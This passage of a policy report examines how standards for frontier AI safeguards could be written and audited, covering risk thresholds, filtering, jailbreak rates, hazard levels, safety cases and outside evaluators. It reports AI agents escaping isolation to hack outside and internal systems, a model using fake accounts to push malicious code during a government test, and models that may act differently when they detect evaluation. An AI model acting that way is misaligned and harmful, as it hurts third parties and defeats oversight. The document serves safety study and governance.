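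A rival's release may also be temporary. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a company can quickly withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. The availability of a closed model is therefore a poor justification for releasing another model's weights. Tse and colleagues suggest lighter checks for open models that are much less capable than the best closed ones. Those checks could be too lenient if the closed models have strong safeguards, because a weaker open model with its safeguards removed may be the best one an attacker can use.

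For loss of control, the comparison with rivals makes even less sense, because every developer's system could escape control separately, whereas an attacker needs only one helpful model. A commenter on the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* imagines three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The first two create a 96% chance of catastrophe, so the third adds only about three percentage points and would look fairly safe on a marginal test. A standard could avoid this by requiring developers to meet the tolerance against a fixed baseline and to report any comparison with rivals separately.

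### Numbers without a base rate

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. For cybercrime, past attack rates and incident reports provide a starting point. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses them to estimate each step of an attack without AI, then adds the model's effect. For sophisticated biological attacks, the modern base rate is effectively zero, so experts can't check their estimates against real attacks.

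Ratios can hide this problem. In Anthropic's trials, access to Claude Opus 4.5 raised experts' scores on biological protocols by a factor of 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Even if twice the score meant twice the chance of a successful attack, the added risk would depend on the original chance. With ten attempts a year, doubling a chance of 0.00001 adds a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, while doubling a chance of 0.001 adds 1 in 100.

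A developer under pressure to release a model has a reason to choose a lower risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate each stage of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to bias the overall estimate. Until the methods improve, they want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them.

Avoiding numbers doesn't remove the uncertainty. The EU's code of practice lets developers describe a risk in words such as "moderate", as Ziosi and colleagues note. Two experts could both call the attack in the worked example moderate while one puts p<sub>1</sub> at 0.00002 and the other at 0.002. The first would think the model needs no safeguards, and the second would want safeguards that stop 99.5% of the added successes. If they had to publish their estimates, everyone could see the disagreement before the release.

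## What a safeguard is and what a safeguard standard has to specify

In the worked example with ten attempted attacks a year, the safeguards had to stop about 95% of the extra successful attacks the model made possible. A safeguard standard has to turn a figure like that into requirements that engineers can meet and outsiders can test. This is hard partly because safeguards can have little in common, ranging from removing web pages from the training data to locking a server room.

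### Where safeguards act

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026), by the research organisation GovAI, sorts current practice into five measures: filtering the training data, training the model further, monitoring, controlling access, and testing before release. The paper is about misuse by outsiders such as terrorists, so its list doesn't cover model theft or trouble inside the company. The list also includes testing, which lowers risk only if the developer acts on the results. Sorting safeguards by where they act is more useful for writing a standard.

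The earliest place for a safeguard is the training data, where a developer can remove dangerous material so that the model never learns it. This helps even if an attacker later gets full control of the model. In their November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) conclude that this may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. But training sets are so large that nobody can be sure of finding every dangerous page, and much dangerous knowledge is also useful. For example, a model that knows nothing about software flaws can't help anyone fix them. Attackers can also add their own material to the training data, and as few as 250 malicious documents can make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase.

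Developers also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. This stops casual misuse, but the model still has the knowledge, and people can often extract it by disguising their requests. Further training can weaken good behaviour in unexpected ways. For example, after researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

Filters on questions and answers are easier to change, because a developer can update one without retraining the model, as Anthropic did to bring back Fable 5. Filters miss some disguised harmful requests and block some harmless ones, and making them stricter reduces the first error but increases the second. Attackers can also automate the search for gaps. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, described an automated technique that generates universal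 jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Limits on access let a developer give a vetted virologist more help than an anonymous user, and close the accounts of people who keep asking for help with weapons. One careless organisation with access can undermine these limits. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April 2026, on the day Anthropic released the model to a small set of partners.

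Filters and access limits run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy of the model's weights. Developers protect the weights with encryption and by restricting which employees and machines can reach them. The usual weak points are people and mistakes, such as a stolen password, a bribed employee or a wrong setting. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Claude Code is an application, not a model, but a company that exposed model weights in the same way could never get them back.

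Companies also use their strongest models themselves, often before anyone else can. Internal oversight includes isolated test environments, monitors that watch what AI agents do, and rules about which actions need a person's approval. It protects against loss of control and against misuse by staff. Its weaknesses showed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability at cyberattacks. The models then got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Tests of dangerous abilities often require weaker refusals, so isolation has to be especially good during them.

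Government testers have the same problem. During a routine cyber test at AISI, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on).

### How well safeguards hold

The best-known measurements concern prompt injection, in which an attacker writes an input to bypass a model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues collected the success rates that developers reported for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The rates fell slightly, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. One study crowd-sourced attacks and recorded more than 60,000 that succeeded.

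How often a safeguard fails depends heavily on how many tries an attacker gets. If every try had the same independent chance of success, a safeguard that blocked 93% of tries would still let about half of attackers succeed within ten. To stop 95% of attackers, it would have to block 99.5% of tries if each attacker made ten, and 99.95% if each made a hundred. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the required rates are probably even higher.

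By the same arithmetic, an access limit can help a mediocre filter. If the developer closed an account after three blocked requests, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 50% to about 19%, as long as the attacker couldn't open another account.

Combining safeguards in this way is known as defence in depth, and Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly rely on it. How much it helps depends on whether the safeguards miss the same attacks. Suppose a model's refusals, the filter on questions and the filter on answers each miss one attack in ten. If the misses are independent, one attack in a thousand gets through all three. If all three miss the same attacks, because the same disguise works against each, one in ten gets through. Testing each safeguard separately can't distinguish these cases, so a standard should require testers to attack the complete system.

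Tests of data filtering measure how much a model knows and how hard it is to put missing knowledge back. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy above random guessing on a test of harmful abilities fell by 33%. On four-choice questions, where guessing gets 25%, a drop of that size would take a model from 40% to 35%, for example. The models kept their useful abilities, but the reduction in dangerous knowledge was modest.

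*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a stronger result. Researchers from AISI, the University of Oxford and the AI research group EleutherAI filtered out text related to biological threats, trained several models from scratch, and then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text, very roughly 2,000 books. Earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training, had rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps. AISI describes filtering as more than ten times as effective as those methods against this kind of attack, without a significant loss of performance.

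These models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. They could still use dangerous information that someone gave them in a request, so filtering is much less useful for a model that can search the web for the missing information.

In October 2026 AISI published a test of filtering in open-weight protein models, which anyone can download. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, and biologists use them to predict what a protein does or to design new ones. AISI found filtering effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", which is further training on a chosen set of examples. Many protein sequences are in public databases, so someone with the model may be able to obtain the missing data and train the model on it. The durability that *Deep Ignorance* found in language models therefore may not carry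 over to biological models.

### What a usable standard must state

Suppose a developer can't rule out that its chat model, which knows a lot of virology, would help a novice make a biological weapon. A standard for the model's safeguards first has to describe who the attacker is, what the attacker wants, and how much skill, money and time the attacker has. The description has to be more specific than "misuse" so that a tester can imitate the attacker, for example "one person with basic training in biology, a month to work and no accomplice in the company". Without this description, a developer can pass by testing against people who give up after an hour.

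The standard next has to specify how strong the safeguard must be, which should follow from how much risk someone has decided to accept. Official documents are often vague about this. In July, Rep. Trahan's office (2026) described a bill under which licensed assessors would judge whether a developer's measures achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". That phrase prescribes a result, but an engineer can't build to it until somebody says what level is acceptable.

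The standard also has to specify the test, including who attacks the system, for how long, with how many tries, and what counts as a successful attack. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one try in 200 succeeds, testers need about 600 tries in a row without a success, but 600 variations of one attack would be much weaker evidence than 600 different attacks.

The developer has to keep evidence, including a full record of every attack, successful or not, and the exact versions of the model and filters. Without the version numbers, nobody can tell whether the filter that passed in March is the one running in June. The developer also needs to explain why the evidence supports its conclusion. In May 2025, AISI published an example of such an argument, known as a safety case, for safeguards against misuse.

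Finally, a standard needs a deadline for repairs, because some safeguards will fail. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons might justify a deadline of hours, with the model refusing all virology questions in the meantime. A minor gap could wait weeks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a procedure for critical safety incidents that covers detection, investigation, mitigation and reporting to outsiders. A common standard could set a time limit for each stage and specify the consequences for missing it.

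A design standard covers these points by prescribing a measure, and a performance standard by prescribing a result. For the virology model, the two versions might look like this:

| | Prescribes a measure | Prescribes a result |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A novice who wants a biological weapon | The same novice, with a month and up to 100 tries |
| Strength required | A filter checks every question and answer about virology | At least 95% of such novices get no useful help |
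| Test | An inspector confirms that the filter is running | Outside testers play the novice against the complete system |
| Evidence | Settings and activity records | Full record of the attacks, with the versions tested |
| Repair | Turn the filter back on within an hour | Get back to 95% within a week, and refuse virology questions until then |

The inspector's job is much easier under the first version, but a filter that misses half of all dangerous questions would pass. Under the second version, the developer could remove the dangerous knowledge from the training data instead of using a filter, but the test would cost more, and its result would depend on whether the testers were as inventive as real attackers.

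Prescribing results seems better for refusals and filters, because testers can attack them thousands of times and count the failures. It works badly for protecting model weights, because theft is rare and a skilled thief leaves no trace. A company that has never noticed a theft may still have lost its model. For weights, a standard should prescribe measures such as encryption and a short list of people with access, then have skilled testers try to break in.

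Requiring a process isn't enough. METR (2025) published an example company safety framework that draws mainly on the EU's code of practice, but warned that it did not believe the example "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

### Hazard levels modelled on biosafety

A standard also needs a rule for which safeguards each model requires. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American policy paper from November, proposes a common scale of hazard levels. It argues that the United States sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards, while AI companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough.

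Under the proposal, several federal bodies would jointly set the levels and the safeguards that each level requires. These bodies include the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for implementing them. Federal examiners based inside the companies would then check that each model's safeguards match its level.

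One of the paper's models is the set of four biosafety levels that American laboratories use. At level 1, scientists work with microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and the precautions are mostly basic, such as washing hands. At level 4, where they handle viruses such as Ebola, they work in suits with their own air supply or through gloves built into sealed cabinets. The level depends on the work as well as the microbe. A hospital laboratory that tests blood for HIV needs fewer precautions than a laboratory that grows the virus in large amounts.

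An AI scale would need the same flexibility, because a model's danger depends partly on the tools it can use. It would also need a separate level for each type of danger. If a model were excellent at finding software flaws but poor at biology, a single overall level would either burden biologists needlessly or provide too little protection against hackers.

A common scale would let outsiders compare models from different companies, which the companies' own labels don't allow. It would also take the choice of level away from the company that profits from a low one. But the paper doesn't define any levels or list the safeguards for them, so the agencies would have to work out the threat, strength, test, evidence and repair time for each. Six months is very little time for this, judging by the slow work on defining a reportable cyber incident.

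Testing the levels against real incidents should work better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because there have been almost no biological attacks to compare with. Agencies would have to rank AI models partly by expert judgement, whereas microbiologists could rank germs by the infections they had caused in people. Agencies should publish their judgement so that others can challenge it.

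The agencies would also have to assign each model a level based on what it can do with its safeguards off. Otherwise a very dangerous model with a good filter could get a low level, and the developer would then no longer have to run the filter.

### Open-weight models

Filters and access limits don't protect a model once its weights are public, and refusals don't last either. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. That leaves filtering the training data as the main technical safeguard, and AISI's protein test shows that it may fail too.

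A hazard scale can handle this if it specifies what an attacker is assumed to be able to do to the model. For example, a standard could require that an open-weight model still lack a dangerous ability after testers have trained it further on 300 million tokens of relevant text, as in *Deep Ignorance*, and given it a search tool. Developers could release the weights of any model that passed. If no model could pass at the higher levels, the scale would in effect forbid developers to release weights at those levels.

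The standard's repair deadline would be useless here, because a developer can't fix copies on other people's computers. The safety margin before release therefore has to be larger. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, lists "stronger safeguards for irreversible release" among the gaps to fill.

Withholding model weights has drawbacks. Researchers use open models to study how AI works and to reproduce one another's results, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers of closed models often adopt safety techniques from open ones. An American rule also wouldn't bind foreign developers. In mid-2026, AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to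 ten months through most of 2025.

If that gap holds, a hazard level for cyberattacks would give defenders a few months to use the closed models to find and repair software flaws. A level could therefore specify when a developer may publish weights, as well as whether it may. Delay helps less against biological threats, because defences take years to build.

### A failure that adds little danger

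A hazard level describes what a model could do without safeguards, so it can't determine how serious a particular gap in those safeguards is. A model at a high hazard level might have all the required safeguards and still be vulnerable to a jailbreak that works for one narrow task. If any failure put the developer in breach, hardly any model could stay online, because attackers with ten tries succeed about half the time. But if only catastrophic failures counted, developers could leave small gaps open for months.

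The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a separate system that grades jailbreaks by how much ability an attacker gains, how wide a range of tasks they work for, and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, November 2026). The system resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and helps companies decide what to repair first. A standard could use the hazard level to set the safeguards a model needs and the jailbreak's grade to set the repair deadline.

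The jailbreak that led to the June shutdown of Fable 5 would have received a low grade for ability gained if graded on Anthropic's account of it, and probably a high grade if graded on David Sacks's. A low grade would have meant a deadline for repair instead of a shutdown. The grading system would therefore help only if someone independent assigned the grades.

Grading each jailbreak separately could also understate the danger. An attacker might use one narrow jailbreak to find a flaw, another to write the code that exploits it, and a third to hide the intrusion. Each would get a low grade for scope, though together they cover most of an attack. A standard should therefore have testers combine all the gaps a developer has left open, and should shorten the deadline if the combination is dangerous.

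As with marginal risk, the standard would also have to set a fixed baseline. Otherwise, every grade for ability gained would fall whenever a careless competitor released a model.

The forum's members include the companies responsible for fixing the jailbreaks, and a low grade saves them work. Software companies have the same incentive when they score flaws in their own products, but outsiders can publish competing scores, as NIST has long done in its National Vulnerability Database. AI testers could publish competing grades too if developers gave them the details of a jailbreak before the repair deadline passed.

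## How outsiders can check that a standard is met

A developer's claim that its virology filter stops 95% of novices may well be right, but people outside the company can't tell unless someone checks it. How useful the check is depends on what the checker can see, who pays the checker, and whether the developer can block publication of an unfavorable result.

### Five forms of checking

In a self-declaration, the developer states that it meets the standard. An internal audit is done by a team that works for the company but reports to its board, so that the managers whose work it examines can't overrule it. In an independent audit, an outside party examines whether the developer meets stated requirements. In government testing, officials run the model themselves, mostly to find out what it can do. In certification, an outside body compares the organisation with a published standard and then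 issues a formal document.

| Form | What the checker sees | Who pays | What a clean result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Everything, if the company chooses to look | The developer | The developer will put its name to the claim |
| Internal audit | Nearly everything, including staff and incident records | The developer | The safeguards the auditors examined worked at the time, according to people on the payroll |
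| Independent audit | Whatever the developer or the law allows | Usually the developer | The developer met the stated requirements, as far as the evidence it supplied shows |
| Government testing | The model, often with its safeguards off, but little of the company | Taxpayers | Testers with limited time did not find the danger they were looking for |
| Certification | The records and samples that the standard calls for | Usually the developer | The organisation met the text of the standard when the examiner visited |

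AI companies already hold certificates for information security, and they ask outside specialists to test models for particular dangerous abilities. But Gomez, Buick and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking whether companies followed their own safety frameworks (*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, 2025).

An auditor can use records and interviews to confirm that a developer ran every test it promised and that a senior officer signed the risk assessment. Even a perfect check of this kind would not show that the model is safe, because the tests may have been too easy. A developer that fails the check because it forgot the signature may still have a harmless model. Assessing the model itself takes experiments and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

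Written procedures can also differ from what staff do, and an auditor who reads only the procedures will miss the difference. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and a policy for handling incidents, as Gomez and colleagues point out, but it left known software flaws unrepaired, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

### A safety case and its weakest link

A safety case is a structured argument from evidence to the claim that the residual risk is acceptable. It breaks that claim into smaller ones that outsiders can test separately. For the virology model, suppose the developer wants to show that it adds a risk of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year, using the figures from the earlier example with ten attempted attacks. Its safety case might look like this:

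| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Without safeguards, the model would add a risk of at most 19 in 10,000 a year (**weakest link**) | Trials with novices, and experts' estimates | There are almost no real attacks to compare with, so the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten |
| 2. The safeguards stop at least 95% of the added successes | Sixty outside testers each play the novice for a month, and none gets useful help | Real attackers are more inventive than the testers |
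| 3. The tested safeguards cover every route to the model | Version records and activity logs | One product sends questions to the model without the filter |
| 4. Nobody has stolen the weights | Attempted break-ins by skilled testers | A good thief left no trace |

If all four claims are true, the added risk is just under 1 in 10,000. The second claim has decent statistical support, because sixty failures in a row give 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of people like the testers would succeed. But if the first estimate is too low by a factor of ten, the same safeguards leave an added risk of about 10 in 10,000. To fix this, the developer needs better evidence about attacks or a much stronger filter, not more tests of the current one.

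The third claim can also fail. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in a classifier and revised its assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

A safety case can also reach the right conclusion by a bad argument, which a bare verdict of "low risk" would hide. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

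### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most instructive outside check so far concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of mid-July, up from its previous rating of "very low".

The argument has eight main claims. For example, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that is present in all situations. It also claims that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment it knows about, or from misalignment that appears only in certain situations. It claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from severe misalignment that is present in all situations and that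 nobody knows about.

Three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing its comments.

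Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They agreed with the rating mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training.

A low rating could depend on the models being well aligned, on safeguards that would stop a misaligned model, or on the models being too weak to cause a catastrophe. METR found the evidence for alignment inadequate, and even Anthropic was only mildly confident in its safeguards against the worst kind of misalignment. The remaining argument is that a model that can't carry out a long, complicated plan without people noticing can't do catastrophic harm that way, whatever its goals.

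Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, and some of these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the risk was low.

The public and private versions also differed in the section on automated AI research. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the expected pace. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of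 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

An assurance based on a model's weakness also goes out of date quickly. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and the tests could not establish an upper limit to its abilities. METR then judged from several kinds of evidence that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also getting harder to measure. A "low" rating for July's models therefore gives little assurance about their successors.

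### Building an internal audit team

Internal auditors could routinely examine the evidence that companies keep from outsiders. Most of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded had not promised such audits. Gomez and colleagues explain how a frontier developer could set up an internal audit team, drawing on professional auditing standards and on practice in banks and other industries. They compare designs but do not test any of them at an AI company.

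Outsiders can audit the model, the systems around it, or the company's governance. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists, and the results go out of date as people find new jailbreaks. Governance audits can't show whether a filter works, but they are cheap, and they stay valid for longer because companies seldom change who can stop a release.

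The hardest trade-off is between access and security. Suppose auditors want to know whether a company's virology filter works. They can learn from the company's policies that it intends to have one, and from the technical documentation whether the filter's design covers every product. Interviews and incident records might reveal that engineers switch it off when it slows a launch. To find out how often it fails, the auditors need logs, test results and perhaps the model itself. But these are also what a thief or weapon-maker would most want, and each additional person with access is someone an attacker can bribe or trick.

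Auditors can give "reasonable assurance" if they have seen enough evidence, but otherwise they should give only "limited assurance" and explain what they could not examine. A standard could require developers to publish which of the two they received, so that a company that shows its auditors very little can't advertise the result as a full audit.

Access can also be partial. The evaluation group Apollo Research got access to the written reasoning of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to look for signs of scheming, but only for a limited time and with a cap on how much it could request. Companies can instead have auditors work in a secure room that they can't take data out of.

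Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor, employed by the company, who can bring in outside specialists. The chief auditor could examine the most sensitive material, and the specialists would rely on answers the auditor had verified. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but outsiders would again have to take an employee's word for some of the most important evidence.

Audits are also hard to time. Most industries audit high-risk areas every year, but frontier developers were releasing a major model about every 110 days, so a company could release three models between audits. Quick reviews take six to eight weeks and give only limited assurance, so the paper recommends them for unexpected problems and annual audits for things that change slowly.

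### Who the auditors depend on

In September 2026, after Dario Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, the blogger SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR could not be a real check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had disclosed the ties, and that it works in a shared building with some employees of AI companies. An accountant with comparable personal ties to a client might have to step aside.

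METR has shown some independence from Anthropic. It has twice told the company in public that its evidence was inadequate, and it did its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 without pay, so Anthropic couldn't threaten to withhold a fee. But even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's permission for access. Anthropic supplied most of the evidence, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, and could review and edit the summary before METR approved it (METR, 2026).

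Anthropic has since loosened its control. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team much the same access as employees. A month earlier, Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff now have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

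In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers speed up their work, which may well be true. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers can't check its reasoning, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

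Even preparing for an outside check can uncover problems. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models broke into real systems, and found three. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

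The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes assessors who don't need the developers' money. It criticises Executive Order 14409 for having the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard for dangerous cyber abilities and decide which models meet it, because no outside expert can then catch a mistake. It recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the models. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

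This would deal with fees better than Ball's plan for private auditors. It would also add people with experience in cybersecurity, though it's less clear that many people at these centres can judge whether a model is misaligned. And the assessors would depend for funding on the Pentagon, which spent much of 2026 in court against Anthropic. A company in that position could reasonably ask for an assessor with a different sponsor. Assigning assessors at random, as Anthropic has suggested, would help only if the pool included some that the Pentagon doesn't fund.

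### Requirements too vague to audit

Auditors have as much trouble with vague wording as regulators do. The Federation of American Scientists found that the executive order lets "trusted partners" use new models early without saying who qualifies. The Federation proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on what an organisation does, such as running a power grid, which an auditor could easily check.

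Better drafting won't help where nobody can measure what the standard limits. METR had extensive private data on the pace of Anthropic's research and could still say only that the early warning threshold had plausibly been reached. Much of the evidence had more than one reasonable interpretation, and the company's own researchers were very uncertain too. More access would probably not have settled the question. A standard therefore has to specify what happens when the auditor can't tell whether a threshold has been crossed. For severe risks, it would be prudent to assume it has been until the developer produces better evidence, although this would sometimes impose burdensome safeguards on harmless models.

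### Models that recognise a test

Government testers don't depend on a developer's fees, but a model may detect the test and behave differently. In AISI's cyber test of Mythos 5, the testers asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. The model's unsanctioned actions affected outsiders in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

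XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models could tell they were being evaluated. Counting incidents in tests can't resolve this disagreement. If a new model got through 43 runs without incident, the testers could be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 7% of such runs. That figure would apply to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way there, and more runs of the same test wouldn't show whether it does.

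Believing that a situation is a test might also make a model behave worse. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had connected them to the internet. An auditor who sees bad behaviour in a test can't be sure it would occur elsewhere, either.

None of the proposals for better-funded or better-placed auditors solves this. The most promising partial remedy is to examine what models do in everyday work, where they have less reason to suspect a test. Evaluators with employee-like access could do this, but there is far too much for people to read. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, and a first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Anthropic had Claude read the flagged transcripts, which would have taken six people almost 13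 years if each read one a minute for eight hours every working day.

Gomez and colleagues note that automated audit tools need to be audited themselves, and this is a greater concern when the tool is closely related to the model it examines. An outside auditor could secretly add transcripts of known misbehaviour to those being scanned and count how many the scan finds. If it found 95 out of 100, the auditor would have some idea of how often the scan misses that kind of misbehaviour, but not of how well it detects kinds that nobody thought to add.

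## Voluntary guidance and commitments from the US federal government

Since 2023, the US federal government has written several sets of requirements that an auditor could check a frontier AI developer against, nearly all of them voluntary. The only broad federal duty on frontier developers, to report to the government on their strongest models, lasted less than fifteen months.

### NIST's risk management framework

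The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory in the Commerce Department, has no power to regulate AI companies. Congress instructed it to write a voluntary framework for AI risk, and NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Any organisation that builds or uses AI can apply the framework, from a bank with a credit-scoring program to a frontier developer.

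NIST divided risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. The developer that worried about its coding model helping ransomware gangs would govern the risk by naming the person who can hold back the release and writing down how staff should raise concerns. Staff would map the risk by listing who will use the model, with which tools, and who could be hurt. They would measure it by testing how well the model hacks and how often its filters fail. The developer would manage it by deciding whether to release the model, adding safeguards and preparing for an attack. These functions largely overlap with the ISO cycle but put more emphasis on governance, which applies throughout the other three.

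NIST stated that its framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance. It advised organisations facing catastrophic risks to safely stop development and use until they can manage those risks. But each organisation judges for itself when it has reached that point, so two developers could follow every step, get the same test results and make opposite decisions about whether to stop.

In July 2024 NIST published a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI. It covers twelve risks, ranging from help with chemical and biological weapons to confident false statements, and suggests more than 200 actions, from which developers can choose. The framework stayed in place after the change of president in January 2025, but that July the new administration used its AI Action Plan to ask NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

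### Executive Order 14110

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary promises to the Biden White House. They agreed to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect unreleased model weights. The government set no penalty for breaking these promises.

President Biden went further on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to require reports from developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much computation at the time. The order gave officials no power to block a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department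 proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Donald Trump returned to office.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The revocation ended the reporting duty but did not withdraw the guidance NIST had already published. Three days later, Trump told agencies to review everything they had done under the order.

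### The misuse drafts and the change to CAISI

The most relevant of those documents for frontier AI, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), was still a draft. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST in late 2023, published it in July 2024. "Dual-use" here means that a general-purpose model could also do serious harm.

The institute organised the draft around seven objectives. A developer would anticipate how people might misuse a planned model, plan how to manage that risk, and protect the model against theft. It would then measure the risk, release the model only once the risk was under control, watch for misuse afterwards, and publish information about all this. A second draft, from 15 January 2025, added material on cyberattacks, on chemical and biological weapons, and on models with public weights.

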